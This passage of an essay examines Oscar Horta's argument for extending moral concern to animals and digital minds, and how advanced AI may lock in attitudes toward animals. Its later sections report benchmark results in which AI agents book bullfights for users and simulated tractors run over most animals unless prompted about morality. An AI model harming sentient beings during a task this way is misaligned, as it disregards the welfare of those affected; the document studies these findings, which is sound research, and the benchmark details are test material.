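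The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave two further reasons for doubt in 2013. First, people's values change when they reflect, so they may come to care about all sentient beings anyway, and advocacy would then add little. Second, if reflection doesn't lead them there, advocates may be competing with people who promote opposing values, and much of the effort on both sides would cancel out. The second worry seems weaker for Horta's cause than for most, because few people want animals or machines to suffer for its own sake, and opponents object mainly to what they would have to give up to stop it. The first is harder to answer, though it depends on people having the time and inclination to reflect before they act on a large scale.

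### Are the long-run effects too hard to predict?

Critics of longtermism often accept that the far future matters but deny that we can foresee how our actions will affect it. O'Brien replies by appealing to persistent states, which are conditions of the world that will probably last for a very long time once they begin. If several such states are possible and we can make a better one more likely, we don't have to trace every consequence of an action over millions of years.

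O'Brien argues that wild animal suffering fits this description. Sentient animals have existed for about half a billion years and have survived several mass extinctions, and Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. Humans could increase and prolong this suffering by taking life to other planets. As a low estimate, O'Brien assumes that ten trillion wild animals die on Earth every year after one minute of net suffering each. That comes to about 19 million years of suffering annually (he gives 18.2 million), or 19 quadrillion over a billion years on one other planet. Cutting the chance of this by 0.1% would be worth as much, in expectation, as ending all food animals' suffering for more than a thousand years.

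O'Brien puts the suffering of animals used for food at 16 billion years annually, over 800 times his low figure for wild animals, so the result of his comparison depends on the billion years and on the 0.1%. He gives no evidence that anything we could do now would change the odds by that much. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter also objected that we can't tell from one terrible minute before death whether the life as a whole was bad.

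The best-supported part of the argument also has little to do with moral persuasion. O'Brien first proposes an international ban on spreading nonhuman life to other worlds and strict decontamination of spacecraft. It is fairly clear how such rules would keep animals off other planets, and they could work even if most people remained speciesist. His argument about space settlement does depend on attitudes. If settlers leave Earth while humans still farm animals, they may take animals with them, and their cultures may then diverge until reformers on Earth can no longer influence them. If humans give up farming animals first, every colony would have to reinvent the practice without any livestock. This gives a definite reason to act early, provided that settlement comes soon and that shipping live animals is worth the expense. O'Brien himself mentions the expense as a reason why people with better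 values would not ship them.

O'Brien also answers the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that helping people has compounding benefits, because they go on to improve the future, whereas helping farmed animals does not. He accepts this for something like pain relief on farms, but says ending factory farming is different because it would spare later animals as well.

### Should preventing extinction come first?

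The philosopher Toby Ord, whom O'Brien criticises for neglecting individual animals, replied in a comment under the paper. Ord thinks animals matter a great deal, now and in the long run. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only moral agents we know of, and if they die out, nothing will be trying to steer the future towards what is good or just. He is not convinced that wild animal suffering makes the living world bad overall. But he agrees that preventing bad values from being locked in could be very important, and calls values about animals "good candidates".

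The two agree more than the exchange might suggest. O'Brien also recommends reducing the risk of human extinction, since without humans wild animals would have more land to live and suffer on, and nobody could ever help them.

Whether human survival is good for animals depends on what the survivors do. Suppose they will either end wild animal suffering on Earth or leave it alone and spread it to nine other planets. Survival then reduces expected suffering only if the first outcome is more than 90% likely. Ord would also count the good things in a surviving civilisation, which could easily change the answer, but they would matter less to someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness. Anthis and Paez ask readers to imagine creating a new world with a 99% chance of perfect lives and a 1% chance of lives worse than any human has endured. Anyone who thinks that 100 days of bliss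 cannot make up for one day of torture should probably refuse to create it.

The better argument for putting extinction first is that extinction is permanent, while a surviving humanity can correct its attitudes later. Ord wants people to protect humanity's potential and then think "very long and hard" about how to use it. On this view, Horta's work is urgent only if values could become fixed, or animals could spread, before that thinking is done. Ord accepts the danger that values could become fixed too early, so the dispute is mostly about how likely that is and how much advocates can do about it.

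### Should advocates work on digital minds directly?

In 2020 Horta could reasonably single out animal activism as work people could already do. It stands out less now that funders are also seeking work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. A group coordinated by Longview Philanthropy issued the first large-scale call for proposals in 2025, according to *Digital minds in 2025*, and *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026) reports another round. The Sentience Institute has also moved toward digital minds. Anthis and Paez wrote in 2021 that concern for farmed animals "may be the gateway" to concern for future beings, but the institute's stated focus is now digital minds, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026). It still surveys attitudes to animal farming, and it is studying spillover in people's dealings with robots in Japan.

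Direct work also risks neglecting some minds, since campaigns for digital minds may succeed first for those that talk and behave like humans. BrianK, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that digital people could make digital animals suffer. Advocates who had argued only that human-like machines deserve rights would have little basis for objecting, whereas Horta's argument covers both digital people and digital animals.

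Another danger is extending concern too far. Anthis and Paez describe a community that shares limited resources among a much larger group when its original, narrower circle was in fact correct, so those with a real claim lose out. They reply that we should weigh each moral view by how likely we think it is to be true, and that most plausible views give sentient beings at least some weight. They add that history contains far more cases of wrongful exclusion than of wrongful inclusion.

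That record may be a poor guide to machines, which people can copy cheaply and which may seem sentient without being so. If a system has a 1% chance of being sentient and we give its interests 1% of their full weight, a million copies still count for as much as 10,000 beings that are certainly sentient. Horta's criterion excludes anything that cannot have good or bad experiences, but it provides no way to identify which machines those are.

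## What does Horta want from the values of advanced AI?

Horta thinks it is crucial that the most advanced AI systems have the least speciesist attitudes possible. His recent statements on AI focus on how it will treat animals rather than on how people should treat it. In a March 2026 interview, he called AI the most important emerging technology for animals, partly because it will speed up the development of all the others. It could help people produce cultivated meat, replace animal experiments and find new ways to help wild animals, but it could also help people expand farms and engineer animals who suffer.

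Value lock-in makes the issue urgent. In 2025 Horta told Q and Jojo that AI systems may become able to "lock in attitudes or ways of behaving toward animals". He thought there might still be time to keep AI from inheriting the speciesist attitudes now built into institutions. If he is right, concern for animals only has to last until AI systems lock it in.

This complicates an argument Horta made in the same conversation. He compared ten people who give up animal products for their health with ten who keep eating them but come to think speciesism is wrong. If the world were about to end, he would prefer the first ten. Since it isn't, he prefers the second ten, because they will talk to people and start a "snowball". But if AI locks in attitudes within a few years, the snowball has little time to grow. Horta's preference could still be right for a different reason. People who reject speciesism,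 unlike those who only change their diet for their health, may write about it, and developers train language models on what people write.

### Farms, chatbots and later systems

Horta worries about the farms AI will help run, the opinions it will spread and the values it will pass on to later systems, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Horta says AI already makes it possible to build much larger industrial farms, and automation could make fish farming profitable in places where labour now costs too much. Giving language models better values would do little to prevent this, since a company can automate a fish farm without using a language model. Regulation or cheaper substitutes for animal products seem more promising.

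Chatbots can spread speciesist values or encourage people to question them. This problem is easier to address because developers can change what their chatbots say. However, Horta doesn't estimate how much chatbots change people's minds about animals.

Horta also thinks future AI systems will very probably inherit, "so to speak", the values that developers teach present ones. This is the hardest of his claims to check. It matters most for a longtermist, because those future systems could have an enormous influence on what the world becomes.

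Horta covers all of this in *AI & Animals*, a documentary he directed with Alba García Bernal. Animal Ethics (2026) released it for free on 1 March. Its 16 contributors include the philosophers Peter Singer, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo. The film also covers how advocates could use AI themselves, for example to plan help for wild animals or to understand what animals need.

According to Animal Ethics, companies currently determine the values of AI systems, so advocates can try to persuade those companies. The organization also expects AI to develop its own goals before long. If so, persuading companies will have a lasting effect only if the values they train now shape the goals AI develops later.

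To support early action, Animal Ethics cites advocates' failure to prevent factory farming, then industrial fish farming, then the growth of insect farming. Horta says nobody worked to prevent the first two. They are therefore good examples of neglect, but they don't show whether early work would have succeeded.

### Does alignment amplify speciesism?

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue intended goals and values. Some developers write down principles and train a model to revise its answers to fit them. Others reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. In *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026), Animal Ethics argues that neither method is neutral, because someone always decides what counts as harm. Developers who train a model to avoid racism but not to consider animals have in effect decided that it may ignore animals'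 suffering. Animal Ethics concludes that aligning AI with prevailing human preferences can amplify speciesism.

This could mean that AI will carry ordinary speciesist attitudes into many more decisions, which only requires models to resemble the people they learn from. It could also mean that models will be more speciesist than people, but the evidence for that is mixed.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test, a benchmark called SpeciesismBench. It contains 1,003 first-person statements, such as praise for a new pigskin jacket, and more than half are about eating meat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and three people checked them. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned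 the use of animals for fur more often (49%) than for meat (28%), much as Western societies do. Newer models did not do consistently better.

A model that labels a statement both speciesist and acceptable contradicts itself under Horta's definition of speciesism, but not under the descriptive definition that François Jaquet prefers. The gap between 86% and 34% may partly reflect which meaning of the word the models learned. The 34% is more informative on its own, but Jotautaitė and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same statements, so we can't use it to determine whether models are more lenient than the public.

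They did compare seven models with people on other measures. On a questionnaire about speciesist attitudes, scored from 1 to 7, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. But when asked to choose between two sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than people showed. When the researchers described a human and a chimpanzee as having equal cognitive capacities, the models had no preference, whereas people favoured the human.

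Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models rank beings by cognitive capacity rather than by species. That would still be speciesism under Horta's wide definition. His objection about status monsters also applies, because an AI that ranked beings by capacity might one day rank humans below itself.

### What AI agents do

Developers have since replaced the models in those tests, and researchers have begun to test what models do when they act for a user. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings. For example, a user might ask for an authentic spectacle in Seville, with a bullfight and a flamenco show among the options. Choosing at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, avoided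 it 19% of the time.

A model can score below chance without being hostile to animals, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to fit each request best. A model that gave users what they seemed to want would score far below 65%. The effect of the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, is more revealing. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when it described a travel company that favours what is good for "the people, animals, and places" on a trip.

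*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, or swerve, which usually took two extra units. The tractors had more fuel than they needed. The instructions said the team's score depended on the harvest, teamwork and morality, but did not define morality.

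With those instructions, five of the six reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ran over fewer than 6% of the animals. Without the mention of morality, all six ran over more than 84%. Every model steered around the rocks, which damaged the tractor if hit, so they could all use the controls. Sparing animals didn't reduce the harvest much either, since GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the best harvest and killed only three animals.

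Even with the moral instruction in place, adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals run over from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. Every model also ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues take as a sign that the models were protecting property. For Horta this is worrying, because most sentient beings are wild animals. The test was a game, though, and models may behave differently with real machinery.

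At least one developer now mentions animals in its published principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among the values they should weigh. Animal Ethics considers this a limited step but thinks it shows that such concern is technically feasible.

So far the line has guaranteed little in practice. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group whose members worked on both tests, ran an earlier version of the travel test on two Claude 4.6 models. CaML reported that the models avoided animal exploitation about 32% of the time, and about 80% when the prompt included a sentence about animal welfare. It called the result an alignment failure. But the constitution asks Claude to weigh animals against other things, including what users want, so the low scores could mean the models gave animals little weight rather than none.

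### How much should advocates ask for?

Animal Ethics describes three levels of alignment with the interests of sentient beings. At the minimal level, a model avoids trivialising their suffering in what it writes. At the basic level, an AI system also avoids causing them significant harm when it can do so with little inconvenience, as when a self-driving car takes a slightly different route. At the strong level, it gives real weight to the interests of all sentient beings, even when that means giving up other goals. HarvestBench tests the basic level almost directly, and most of the models passed only when instructed to be moral.

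Tse, Moret and colleagues, including Peter Singer, argue for at least the basic level in *AI Alignment* (2025). Their premise is that we should prevent harm to animals when this does not involve significant costs, which even someone who gives animals little weight can accept. But much of the harm to animals is costly to avoid, so a system with only basic concern might choose a less painful method of slaughter at the same price, yet could still help run the slaughterhouse.

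Coghlan and Parker objected in 2026 that basic concern is sometimes not enough. According to Moret's *Research* page, the reply accepts an "incrementalist requirement" to go beyond basic concern as doing so becomes feasible and desirable. Basic concern is then a starting point, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much to ask for now.

The philosopher Adrià Moret had already made a more ambitious proposal in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). He proposed that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should directly take the interests of all sentient beings into account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had earlier suggested giving such a system the goal of doing what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Under Yudkowsky's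 proposal, animals would count only as far as those better-informed humans cared about them.

Moret asks us to imagine a superintelligence that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. These people might come to care equally about everyone else after enough reflection, but those left out wouldn't want to rely on that. He argues that exclusion is even more dangerous for animals and digital minds, because humans feel less close to them and already cause animals immense suffering for small benefits.

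The analogy is persuasive about the risk of exclusion, but less helpful for deciding what to build. Women could tell the system what they want, but it is hard to say what a shrimp would want if it knew more, although its interest in not suffering is clearer. Moret says that other considerations could outweigh his reasons and that it may not be best to attempt his proposal in practice. He also cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's objection that it may be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do.

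Others think ordinary alignment work may also protect animals. In March 2026 the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) held a vote on a similar claim: "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." AGI here means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* points out that many people in AI safety have worked on animal welfare, and claims that they have thought more about animals and superintelligence than the animal movement has. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies may not build what these people would choose.

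A LessWrong post comparing types of alignment research gives two further reasons for optimism. Its author suspects that any theoretically sound solution to alignment would have to include concern for all welfare, or respect for every being's preferences. The post also says that avoiding value lock-in requires AI to remain corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The point about corrigibility is stronger, since Horta fears that a mistake about animals will become permanent. But people who are content with how AI treats animals will not correct it unless someone persuades them to.

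"The least speciesist possible" does not commit Horta to any one of these proposals. In the interview he names no training method and no rule for weighing human interests against those of animals. He asks for AI trained in non-speciesist ways or, failing that, in less speciesist ways than now. Equal consideration fits the strong level or something like Moret's proposal, while a small improvement on today's chatbots could meet his minimum request. He could therefore support basic concern as a step but hardly as the goal, because it lets AI impose great suffering on animals whenever avoiding it would mean a significant loss for humans.

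His demand also raises the question of whether companies should give AI values that most of the public does not hold. Animal Ethics can rightly reply that someone has to choose the values, but that does not settle who should. If companies take requests from animal advocates, meat producers can make requests too. Horta's remarks about China suggest a more public route, through government policy. He told Q and Jojo that if the Chinese government merely declared animal welfare a concern, even with little enforcement, this would be a huge step and would carry over into AI policy.

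Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* offers another way to reduce the conflict. Advocates could ask for the fewest and most general values that would still make the future good for animals, perhaps just compassion and fairness towards every being that can suffer, whatever it is made of. This request would also cover digital minds and might meet less resistance. It would leave a future AI to decide questions on which animal advocates disagree, such as how much a shrimp's suffering counts and whether to intervene in nature.

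### Will later systems inherit these values?

Values could plausibly pass from one AI system to the next through training examples. Anima International explains that training a model on ethical cases takes far more examples than people can write, so developers would have to use existing AI systems to write most of them. An older model's standard for a reasonable answer could then affect the new model, even if nobody intended it.

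The results from SpeciesismBench suggest that this inheritance is loose. Three successive Claude Sonnet models condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B condemned 53%, and its later Llama 4 Maverick condemned 43%. If a model's attitudes to animals can shift this much between releases, an improvement that advocates win today may not last. If each new generation of models kept 70% of the improvement, less than 3% would remain after ten generations. Much therefore depends, again, on how soon lock-in happens.

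A company's written principles may outlast the behavior of any one model, because the company can keep using them to train new models until it decides to change them. This fits Horta's view that changing institutional norms, as well as people's minds, can reduce speciesism.

Lasting concern must also extend to new cases, and the travel test's results on this are discouraging. On average, the models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. Across the 13 scenarios, scores tended to be higher where the public had paid more attention to the animals' welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58).

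This is weak evidence because there are so few scenarios, but it suggests that models learn which activities people have criticised rather than a general principle. If so, public campaigns might influence AI through its training data, but animals whom few people discuss, such as farmed insects, would gain little.

Anima International suspects that language models have habits tied to particular contexts rather than general values. It suggests training them on many practical cases that advocates agree about, such as a purchasing agent that pays a little more for higher-welfare eggs. Anima International says nobody yet knows whether this would lead a superintelligence to good answers about, say, using gene drives to end predation.

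*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes ANIMA, a benchmark designed to test for this kind of generalisation. Its 26 questions cover situations that do not appear in the training data, including encounters with fictional species. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores poorly. The design suits Horta's argument, which is about beings that do not exist yet. But ANIMA grades written answers, and a model that reasons well about an imaginary species may still harm real animals when it acts, for example by hitting a boar while driving a car.

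Even tests of behaviour give conflicting results. Of the four models that took both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at avoiding harmful bookings and worst at sparing animals in the field. In both tests, a few words in the prompt changed most models' treatment of animals by more than many of the models differed from one another. If the systems that eventually lock in values are this sensitive to prompts, the people who write their instructions could matter more than the values those systems inherit.
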